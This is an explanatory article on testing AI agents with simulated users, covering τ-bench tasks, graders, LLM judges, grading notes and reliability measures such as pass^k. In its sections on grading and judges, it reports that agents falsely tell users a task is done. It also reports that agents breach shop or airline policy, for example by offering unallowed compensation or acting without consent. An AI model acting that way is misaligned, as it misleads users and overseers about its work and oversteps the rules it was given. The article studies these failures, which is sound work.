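# Evaluating AI agents with simulated users and automated error diagnosis

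## How an agent is tested in conversation with a simulated user

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search through a shop's orders, and by talking to the person it serves. Businesses use agents to book flights, process refunds and answer support requests. To measure how often an agent does this work correctly, developers have it talk to a second language model, called a simulated user, that plays the customer. They then check whether the agent carried out the request.

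One of the most widely used tests of this kind is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), short for Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes the test's design and includes several complete runs, one of which shows all the parts of an agent test.

### One task from start to finish

The fictitious customer Yusuf Rossi has received five items from an online shop and wants to exchange two of them. He wants to exchange his keyboard for a mechanical keyboard with clicky switches, and his thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting, he will take one without a backlight. These details are in the task instruction, which only the simulated user receives. The instruction ends by describing Rossi as detail-oriented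 and wanting everything settled in one go. A description of the user's character, as distinct from the user's request, is called a persona. τ-bench puts the persona and the request in the same paragraph. In another instruction, for example, the customer has a return and two exchanges to arrange and is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

The agent in this run was OpenAI's GPT-4o inside a simple scaffold. A scaffold is everything developers build around the model, including the prompts, the tools and the loop that feeds each result back to it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high on a set of puzzle games once the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. The τ-bench scaffold is simpler. At each turn the model writes either a message to the user or a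 tool call, and it may take at most 30 such actions.

The agent's prompt contains the shop's policy. The agent must verify who the customer is, list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. It may call the exchange tool only once per order, so it has to collect all the items first and remind the customer to check that none is missing. The retail domain has 15 tools, seven of which write to a database of 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can access the database only through these tools. The simulated user sees neither the database nor the tool calls.

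The conversation begins well. The user mentions the order number and "a couple of exchanges", declines to give an email address in a chat, and gives a name and zip code instead, which the policy also accepts. When the agent asks what to exchange, the user mentions only the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the keyboards in stock, finds the RGB version sold out, and offers two others. The user picks the one without a backlight, as the task instruction requires, and confirms. The agent calls the exchange tool, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested" and records a refund of $3.17.

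The user mentions the thermostat only after that. The agent finds a suitable replacement that costs $249.01, gets the user's confirmation again and calls the exchange tool a second time. This time the tool returns an error, because an order with an exchange under way no longer counts as delivered. The agent transfers the user to a human, with a note that wrongly describes the order as "delivered".

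A short program grades the run by comparing the database the agent left behind with the one the correct actions would have produced. The task definition lists those actions in advance. Here, the agent should have made one call to the exchange tool, with both items in it and Rossi's credit card for the price difference. One exchange is missing, so the run scores 0. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as the sum a return would save, and the program searches the agent's messages for it. Yao and colleagues write the score as r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent gets no partial credit.

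A grader turns a run into a score. It can be a program, as in Rossi's case, a person, or a large language model (LLM), which researchers call an LLM judge. LLM judges are useful for questions whose answers aren't in a database field, such as whether the agent explained the cause of a fault. To find out why a run failed, people read its trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and final state.

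### Why the customer's lines cannot come from a script

The second model can be replaced with a customer's lines from a recorded conversation, as in many older datasets for dialogue systems. This takes less compute, but the lines fit only as long as the agent behaves like the one in the recording. Suppose the recorded agent asked Rossi for all his items at once, and his next line was "Yes, the thermostat as well." If the agent being tested asks for his email address first, it gets the line about the thermostat in reply. From then on, the customer's lines no longer match what the agent says, although the agent has done nothing wrong.

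Developers can get around this by grading each reply separately, given the recorded conversation up to that point. But then the agent never has to deal with the effects of its own mistakes, and in Rossi's case the damage from the first exchange appeared only several messages later. Developers can also put the whole request into the first message, as most benchmarks for tool use did in 2024, but then the agent doesn't have to find out what the customer wants or get the customer to take any needed steps.

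Working through a user is a large part of the difficulty. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, gave agents a written ticket describing a phone customer's problem and let them operate every tool themselves, including the ones on the customer's phone. The same agents then had to solve the same problems through a simulated user. The success rate of GPT-4.1 fell by 18 percentage points and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, by 25.

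Before language models, dialogue researchers built simulated users from hand-written rules or symbolic specifications, and those who wanted freer conversation hired people through crowdsourcing platforms. A language model can play a customer from just a paragraph of text, and it words the request differently each time. It is also cheap to run. In 2024, a retail conversation cost Yao and colleagues 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the user. A year later, Barres and colleagues paid about 9 cents per task for the agent and 6 cents for the user.

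Yao and colleagues treat each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an actor that sees only part of the situation it acts on. The state combines the contents of the database with the simulated user's prompt and the conversation so far. An action is a tool call or a message. The same tool call on the same data always gives the same result, but the user's reply to a message is random because it is sampled from a language model. Two runs of the same task can therefore take different courses, although the correct end state is the same.

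This works only if the task instruction leaves a single correct outcome. If Rossi's instruction had not mentioned backlights, the user might have chosen either of the two keyboards, and the grader would have failed an agent that made no mistakes whenever the choice differed from the answer key. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, removed any ambiguity the run revealed, and repeated the process. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never completed successfully. The agent used GPT-4 Turbo in all these checks, which they acknowledge may have biased the tasks.

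### The τ-bench family

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, announced τ-bench in June 2024, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The airline policy is more complicated than the retail one. For example, the number of free bags depends on both membership tier and cabin, and a traveller cannot change a basic economy ticket but can cancel it within 24 hours of booking. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, the model's score fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks but only 4.4 on the retail tasks, which suggests that an agent can do much of the retail work with common sense. With the policy in place, GPT-4o was the best of twelve models. It completed 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks, compared with 20.0% and 10.8% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

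In τ²-bench, which followed in June 2025, the user has tools too. Its new domain is technical support for mobile phones. The simulated user has a mock phone with 30 functions, such as reading the status bar or switching airplane mode on and off. The agent cannot operate the phone, so it has to talk the user through the repair.

Barres and colleagues used a program to generate the telecom tasks in τ²-bench from small building blocks. Each block consists of a command that creates a fault (turn airplane mode on), a command that repairs it (turn airplane mode off) and a check of the end state (the phone has service). The program combines these blocks into 2,285 tasks and confirms that the full set of repairs solves each task and that no partial set does. The benchmark uses 114 of them. τ²-bench also specifies the persona in a separate field, so the same kind of fault can be given to a patient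 office administrator or a flustered retired librarian. GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks but only 34% of telecom tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of telecom tasks.

The third version came out in March 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, it adds a banking domain, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and a voice mode, in which the simulated user interrupts and calls from noisy places. It also corrects many of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, after audits by Amazon and others found wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

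A further offshoot, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), has an AI system build the customer-service agent from a company's records, then tests that agent on simulated users. Agents built by the strongest system, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference agent written by experts. The benchmark replaces every policy value in the airline and retail domains because models may remember the public ones from their training data. Such memorization could also affect any recent score on the original tasks.

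### Current scores

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated τ-bench into Japanese for *J-tau* and ran the English tasks for comparison, providing the newest results for the three older domains. They also found a flaw in how the benchmark averages its results. If a model kept producing empty replies or malformed tool calls, the software treated this as a technical fault and left the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, therefore scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, but only 28.7% when those runs were counted as failures. The correction makes little difference for strong models.

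The best banking score was 25.5% in March 2026 and 37.4% in May, according to the *news* page of Victor Barres, a co-author of the benchmark. The top score has since reached 51.3% on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models. The table compares early scores with the newest ones, using the corrected figures for the older domains.

| Domain | Early score | Newest top score | Sources |
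|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 88.9% (Qwen3.5-397B) | Yao and colleagues; Yano and colleagues |
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2) | Yao and colleagues; Yano and colleagues |
| Telecom | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 98.5% (Qwen3.5-397B) | Barres and colleagues; Yano and colleagues |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | Barres's *news* page; Artificial Analysis |

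Agents have clearly improved a great deal, but the two columns do not measure quite the same thing, because the tasks changed between versions and so did the model that plays the user (GPT-4 in 2024, GPT-4.1 in 2025). A τ-bench score is nearly meaningless without its version and domain. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on a cleaned set without the tasks known to be faulty.

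The top scores may also understate what the best models can do. Yano and colleagues ran the English tasks on eleven models, of which only GPT-5.6 Sol was proprietary. Claude Fable 5, which they tested only in Japanese, completed 99.4% of the telecom tasks. They also judge about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks invalid, so scores in the high eighties may be near the maximum any agent can get. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* entry marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

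### Where such a measurement can go wrong

Even a score reported with its version is an average over runs like Rossi's, and each run can mislead in several ways. The grader may be wrong, because comparing databases does not show whether the agent asked for the customer's consent before making an exchange. The result also depends partly on chance, since in the next run the user might name both items at the start and the same agent might succeed. The simulated user may stray from its instruction or follow it in a way no real customer would. The task may have a faulty answer key, or two right answers where the key allows only one.

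Yao and colleagues attribute Rossi's failed exchange to the agent, which ignored the policy, and argue that real customers do not know a shop's rules either. That seems fair, though the simulated user was instructed to settle everything at once and instead brought up its two items one at a time. An agent that handles every simulated Rossi correctly may still do badly with real customers.

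## Deciding whether the agent completed the task

An agent has completed a task if it has achieved what the user asked for, as far as the rules allow, followed those rules, and told the user what they wanted to know. No program can check all of that directly, so developers check something narrower, which depends on the domain. τ-bench mainly checks the shop's database. The web benchmarks that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues studied in *AgentRewardBench* (2025) check, for example, the address of the final page or the wording of the agent's answer. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Wei, Ma and colleagues had an AI agent write a checking program for each of 33 desktop applications. These programs read saved files, settings and browser data.

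Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), from the software company SAP and Stanford University, argue in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* that this variety hinders a common method of evaluation. They propose that an LLM judge read the record of each run and check it against a list of plain sentences. Their proposal is easiest to assess by applying it and the methods it would replace to the same customer.

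Mei Davis, a simulated shopper in τ-bench who is "in debt and sad today", wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle and refund her credit card.

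### Comparing the result with an answer key

τ-bench compares the final database with a target, which for Davis is a database in which only the correct return has taken place. This requires access to the whole database and its starting contents, which is easy to get in a simulated shop and hard to get on a live website. Every other end state fails, so if Davis agreed to a refund on a gift card instead of her credit card, the agent would fail even though she got what she agreed to.

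The comparison also passes runs that reach the right state in the wrong way, such as by acting without the customer's consent, as Yao and colleagues concede. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 had earned full marks but an LLM judge had flagged a breach of procedure. They confirmed the breach in 30. In some, the agent offered compensation the policy did not allow or misstated the cancellation rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one breach in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That figure probably overstates the harm, because one very common breach was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would mind.

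A second method compares the agent's tool calls with an expected list. It needs only a log of the calls. A strict comparison rejects an agent that reaches the same result by another route, or that makes a mistake and repairs it. A loose comparison, which only checks that the expected call occurs somewhere in the log, can accept a call that had no effect. For example, if the agent exchanges the pet bed first and then calls the return tool with the right arguments, the tool returns an error, as it did for Rossi's thermostat, but the loose comparison still accepts the call because it is in the log.

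τ-bench also searches the agent's messages, in this case for "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that rounds the savings to $54 and $42 fails. An agent that mixes up the two sums passes. Some web benchmarks demand an exact match, which is stricter still: Lù and colleagues describe an agent that failed because it named Acadia National Park in a full sentence instead of giving the name alone. The required text can also be wrong in itself, as in a τ²-bench task from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) that demanded "1628" where the correct total was $708.

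The official τ²-bench grader can combine all three checks, according to *Veritas* (2026). Combining them catches some failures that a single check would miss, since the database comparison detects the return that had no effect, but each added check can also reject a correct run. Lù and colleagues tested rule-based grading on web tasks by having experts label 1,302 runs. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes counted under the benchmarks' own rules, but those rules counted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. A web task often has more acceptable outcomes than a τ-bench task, so these figures do not apply directly to customer service.

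### Checking steps along the way

An answer key that describes only how a task should end gives no credit for a nearly finished task and doesn't show where the agent went wrong. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple, therefore defines milestones, which are events that must happen during a run. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent must switch the service on and look up the contact, in either order, before calling the messaging tool. The message database must then contain the right phone number and roughly the right text.

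The milestones form a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows show which event must come before which. After the run, a program compares each milestone with the messages and with snapshots of the database at every turn, and gives each pairing a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the assignment of turns to milestones that follows the order of the arrows and has the highest average similarity. That average is the score, unless the agent has hit a minefield, an event that must not happen, in which case the score is 0. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for impossible tasks. For example, GPT-4 scored 0 on a task where it had no way to look up the current time, because it made one up and passed it to a tool.

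For Davis, the milestones might be finding the order, telling her both sums and then returning the bottle, with any exchange as a minefield. This would allow detours that a strict list of calls would reject. But an agent that got the order details through a lookup other than the one in the milestone would still lose credit. An agent that returned the bottle and also cancelled another of her orders would get full marks unless someone had foreseen the cancellation and made it a minefield. A comparison of the whole database would catch the extra cancellation.

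Milestones take a lot of work to write. Lu and colleagues say this requires deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision. Two experts wrote the 1,032 test scenarios, one designing them and the other playing the agent to check them. The resulting score is an average similarity rather than a success rate, so GPT-4o's top score of 73.0 does not mean that it completed 73% of the tasks.

### Grading notes

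Chong and colleagues keep the idea of milestones but check them with an LLM judge instead of a program. Each subgoal becomes a grading note, a sentence such as "Agent should enable WiFi". A note can describe a tool call, the order of two calls or something the agent must tell the user.

They took the notes from existing answer keys. τ²-bench already listed the expected tool calls and some plain-language statements, which they used almost unchanged. For ToolSandbox, they gave GPT-4.1 each task's milestones and the arrows between them, and asked it to write one or more notes per milestone, using words like "before" and "after" to express the arrows. They then corrected the notes by hand. They left out the minefields.

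The judge, also GPT-4.1, gets a separate query for each note. The query contains the user's task instruction, the note, the agent's steps and tool calls, its replies, and the full conversation. The judge writes a short argument and ends with a grade, complete or incomplete. The prompt tells it to mark a note as incomplete if the record contains no relevant tool call, whatever the agent told the user. Progress is the share of notes met:

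progress = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Here n is the number of notes, and Jⱼ is 1 if the judge marks note j as complete and 0 if not. Because a language model may answer the same query differently, Chong and colleagues repeat every query and use the majority vote. They count the task as a success if progress reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, the agent must complete every note.

The majority vote conceals how sure the judge was. Chong and colleagues therefore also calculate zⱼ, the share of judge runs that marked note j as complete. The expected progress is the average of the zⱼ, and its variance over judge runs is

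variance = [z₁(1 − z₁) + … + zₙ(1 − zₙ)] / n²

Each note has its own query, so the total variance is the sum of the notes' variances. A note adds nothing to the total if all judge runs agree on it, and adds the most if they split evenly.

Davis's task could have the five notes below. Suppose the agent returns the bottle but miscalculates the saving from the exchange. When it asks Davis for her consent, she replies "whichever saves more". The judge reads the record five times and accepts this reply as a yes in some runs but not in others.

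| Grading note | Judge runs that marked it complete | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Agent should verify the user's identity by name and zip code | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| Agent should tell the user that the return saves $54.04 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| Agent should tell the user that the exchange saves $41.64 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Agent should get the user's consent before the return | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Agent should return the water bottle and refund the credit card | 5 of 5 | 1 |

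By majority vote, progress is 4/5, or 0.8. The expected progress is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.6 + 1)/5 = 0.72. Only the note on consent contributes to the variance, which is 0.6 × 0.4/25 = 0.0096, so the standard deviation is about 0.1. τ-bench would score the same run 0 because "41.64" is missing from the agent's messages. Consent affects the score here, unlike in τ-bench, but only because this list happens to include a note on it.

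The judge's results were usually consistent across runs in the one airline task for which Chong and colleagues describe this variation in detail. GPT-4o-mini attempted the task 20 times, and the judge's runs disagreed widely on only two of those attempts. However, a judge that makes the same mistake in every run has zero variance, and a majority vote can't correct that mistake.

### What remains specific to each domain

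Chong and colleagues used the same judge prompt for flight bookings, shop orders and phone settings, without access to any of the databases. This helps a company that wants to test an agent on a system it cannot inspect. But the notes came from answer keys that experts had already written for each domain. In a new domain, someone has to decide what the agent must do and say, which is much of the work that milestones require. Results are less stable when a model writes new criteria for every evaluation, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found with LiveMCPBench, another test of tool use.

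Grading by notes can also penalize correct solutions. In one ToolSandbox task, the agent has to find the user's oldest message. One of the task's four notes requires the agent to look up the current time, and another requires it to search the messages afterward. An agent that found the message without checking the time would miss both notes and get only half the credit.

Weighting the notes equally is also a problem. Another task, which asks what city the user is in, has seven notes. Six cover the phone's settings, their order and the location lookup, and only the last requires the agent to tell the user the city. An agent that never answers the question could score 6/7, or 86%. In Davis's case, an agent that got everything right except the return would score 0.8, the same as the agent that only got a sum wrong. The score also depends on how finely the author divides the task, since splitting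 one step into two notes doubles its weight.

Wei and colleagues use the same kind of average in OpenComputer, where programs check about seven items per task. GPT-5.4 met 88.4% of the items on average but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks. Partial credit shows how far an agent got, but someone who needs a finished spreadsheet or a refund will care more about the share of tasks fully completed.

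Grading notes can also change which model looks better. Under τ²-bench's own method, Mistral Nemo solved 43% of 21 airline tasks at least once in 20 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini solved 67%. With grading notes and a simulated user who behaved like an expert, Mistral Nemo reached 86% and GPT-4o-mini 62%. Chong and colleagues attribute such reversals to the user's expertise, but the grader changed at the same time, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

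### How often LLM judges agree with people

To check whether a judge is accurate, researchers have people grade the same runs. The simplest measure is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the person agree. Cohen's kappa corrects this share for chance agreement. It is 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always agree.

Chong and colleagues had people check 27 to 42 notes for each combination of agent and benchmark. They counted notes that the human rater found ambiguous as agreement, which raises the figures. For *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three annotators graded 117 runs on several aspects, such as the quality of the agent's plan. Two benchmarks for phone agents, *iOSWorld* (2026) and *iPrefBench* (2026), compared verdicts on whole tasks, with a list of criteria for each. The table also includes results from Wei and colleagues and from Lù and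 colleagues, who tested twelve judges.

| Source | Runs | Judge compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 | Most precise judge: 69.8% of reported successes correct, 83.1% of real successes found |
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | 117 | Kappa 0.64 to 0.86 on the development set, depending on the aspect |
| Wei and colleagues | 120 | 79% agreement on runs, 92.2% on single items |
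| *iOSWorld* | 128 | 89% agreement on runs, kappa 0.77 |
| *iPrefBench* | 100 | 97.0% agreement on runs, kappa 0.94 |
| Chong and colleagues | 9 or 10 per set | Kappa 0.60 to 0.94 on single notes |

People sometimes disagree with each other too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine annotators labelled 931 runs, and pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 88.4% of verdicts. By that standard, the iOSWorld judge did about as well as another person would. The 97% in iPrefBench is higher, but only one annotator graded each run, so there is no human agreement rate to compare it with.

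The result from Lù and colleagues looks much worse than the others, partly because they measured something different. When their most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, reported a success, the agent had failed about 30% of the time. If roughly a quarter of all runs succeeded, as the experts' labels suggest, the same judge agreed with the experts on about 86% of runs. So when most runs fail, a judge can agree with experts on most of them and still be strongly biased towards success. On one web benchmark, the experts put the success rate of an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL at 33.3%, the judge at 52.6% and the benchmark's own rules at 29.5%. In one run, a user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

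A judge can also be less accurate on whole runs than on single items, because one wrong item can change the verdict on a run. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the judge was right on 92.2% of items but on only 95 of 120 runs. Their checking programs, which read the application's state directly, matched the human verdict on 113 runs. The judge did worst where success depended on details that the screenshots did not show.

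Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, which reads only the trajectory, cannot determine whether the database changed unless the trajectory shows it. If a return tool reports success but saves nothing, the judge still counts the last note in Davis's list as met.

Judges can also be wrong when they have the evidence they need. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 τ²-bench runs, of which 1,730 had failed. In 45% of the failed airline runs and a similar share of the failed retail runs, the agent ended by claiming that it had done what the user wanted. Advani then tested how well five LLM judges could tell these false successes from real ones. The results were measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even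 when given the task's specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages, and rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that falsely claimed success.

Advani deliberately picked failures that look like successes, so these numbers do not measure how well judges do on ordinary runs. Advani also treated every τ²-bench score of 0 as a failure, so a judge loses points wherever the answer key is wrong. The judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were older than most of the agents. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge did generally catch false claims that the tool calls exposed. For example, one agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the employee handbook, and the judge detected that the call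 contained no attachment.

Giving the judge more access to the system helps. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could use tools and inspect the environment scored 0.13 higher on average than judges that could not, on a 0-to-1 scale that accounts for both missed successes and false ones. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives its judge a list of the changes the agent made to the database. Either approach would catch the return that was never saved, but both require the system access that grading notes were meant to avoid.

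## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

A grade covers only one run, and an agent may perform differently the next time it tries the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third. The first run shows that the agent can do most of the task, but a reliable agent would do the task every time.

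Researchers measure ability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. With τ-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k ("pass hat k"), which is the probability that all k runs succeed. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

### Estimating both from the same runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the n runs, where C(n,k) is the binomial coefficient n!/(k!(n−k)!). Of these selections, C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n−c,k) contain only failures. The estimates are therefore

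pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

For example, an agent might succeed in six of eight runs. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs. Fifteen contain only successes and none contains only failures, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21, and pass@4 is 1. Developers calculate these values for each task and then average them over all tasks.

The simpler estimate, the success rate c/n raised to the power k, overestimates reliability on average. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25. In two runs, it succeeds twice with probability 1/4, once with probability 1/2 and never with probability 1/4. The squared success rates are 1, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.375 when weighted by these probabilities. The formula above gives 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.25 with the same weights.

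Averaging the success rate over tasks first and then raising it to the kth power is also wrong, because it treats all tasks as equally hard. With its average 61.2% chance of success on every retail task, GPT-4o would have had a pass^8 of 2%. Yao and colleagues measured almost 25%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

Two agents with the same success rate can differ a lot in reliability. For example, a specialist might always solve half the tasks and solve each of the others in one run out of two, while a generalist solves each task in three runs out of four. Both succeed in 75% of runs. The specialist's pass^4 is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5⁴ = 0.531, and the generalist's is 0.75⁴ = 0.316. But the generalist has the higher pass@4, because it fails all four runs on only one task in 256.

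| Measure | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 = pass^1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| pass^4 | 0.531 | 0.316 |
| pass^8 | 0.502 | 0.100 |
| pass@4 | 0.969 | 0.996 |

The gap between the two measures is large for real agents too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent repairs software and unit tests check the result. An agent based on DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A stronger agent based on Devstral-2 solved 63.5% on an average run, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) found a median gap of 0.44 between pass@k and pass^k for the accuracy of twelve voice agents.

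### Why runs of the same task differ

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, but runs can still differ because rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change which token ranks first. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

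A small difference in reasoning can determine whether a run succeeds. Qwen3-32B attempted the same change to the web framework Django twice at temperature 0, and its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. It then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. The first plan led it to search a single file and patch the wrong place, while the second led it to search the whole directory and write a correct patch.

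In conversations, the simulated user also adds variation. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the user's to 1, so most of the deliberate randomness in the original τ-bench came from the user. They intended this, because a customer service agent should handle the same request in different words. But pass^k also falls when the simulated user makes a mistake. Bogavelli and colleagues had to regenerate 12% of conversations in one check, nearly always because the user had strayed from its instructions. Changing the model that plays the user can also shift the average score. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent scored between 0.644 and 0.796 depending on the user model.

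A program that grades by comparing databases adds nothing to this variation. An LLM judge may add some, which repeated queries like those of Chong and colleagues can measure. The agent's share is harder to separate from the simulated user's, because each reply depends on everything the other side has written. Even with the user's temperature at 0, small differences build up over a conversation, as *VitaBench* (2025) reports for agents.

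Finally, the score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Fifty other airline tasks of the same kind would have given a different result, even if the agent, the user and the grader had behaved identically every time.

### How far a score can be off by chance

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks, drawn at random from all tasks of that kind, and an agent attempts each one n times. If pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t, then

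variance of the score = [variance of pₜ across tasks + average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) / n] / T

With one run per task, the variance of the measured success rate simplifies to p(1 − p)/T, where p is the overall success rate and T is the number of tasks. For a true rate of 60% and 50 tasks, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4/50 = 0.0048, and its square root, the standard error, is 6.9 percentage points. A 95% margin is about twice that, or ±14 points, so the agent could easily score anywhere from 46% to 74%. A margin of ±3 points would take about 1,000 tasks.

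Repeated runs shrink only the second term. With one run on each of 50 tasks, the specialist and the generalist both have a margin of ±12 points. Eight runs per task reduce the generalist's margin to ±4 but the specialist's only to ±8, because the specialist's score still depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks are easy for it. For the same reason, the spread between reruns understates the uncertainty about new tasks. For the Devstral-2 agent, the standard deviation over ten reruns was 1.1 points, but the formula gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for one run on 500 new tasks.

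Small differences in leaderboard scores therefore mean little. On Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard that uses 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, the two most accurate agents score 83.1% and 80.8%. With five runs per task, they differ by three successful runs out of 130. The margin of error for the top score alone is at least ±6 points, and would be ±14 if all five runs of each task had the same outcome.

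Comparing two agents task by task is better because a hard task then counts against both, but one task can still decide the comparison. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, and on one task its lead was 0.300. A significance test on two single runs can't solve this because it doesn't show how much each configuration varies between runs.

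Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of the whole benchmark each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With typical variation on their 500 tasks, detecting a 5-point improvement takes two runs, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Smaller benchmarks need more runs. Many published improvements are 2 to 3 points and are based on a single run.

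### Four dimensions of reliability

An agent can get the same result every time and still be hard to rely on, for example if it fails whenever a customer makes a typo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws on how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars to derive four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

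| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of successful runs |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between runs' action sequences, relative to their length |
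| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with renamed data fields and other date formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
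| Predictability | Discrimination | Probability that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that have one |

The specialist's outcome consistency is 0.5 and the generalist's is 0.25. An agent that fails every task has a perfect 1, so outcome consistency is only useful alongside accuracy. With few runs, the measured value is also too high on average. Over five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would average about 0.2 instead of 0.

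Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and work with files. Each agent attempted every task five times. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each request five ways, with typos and abbreviations, and a program injected faults into a fifth of the tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record for violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

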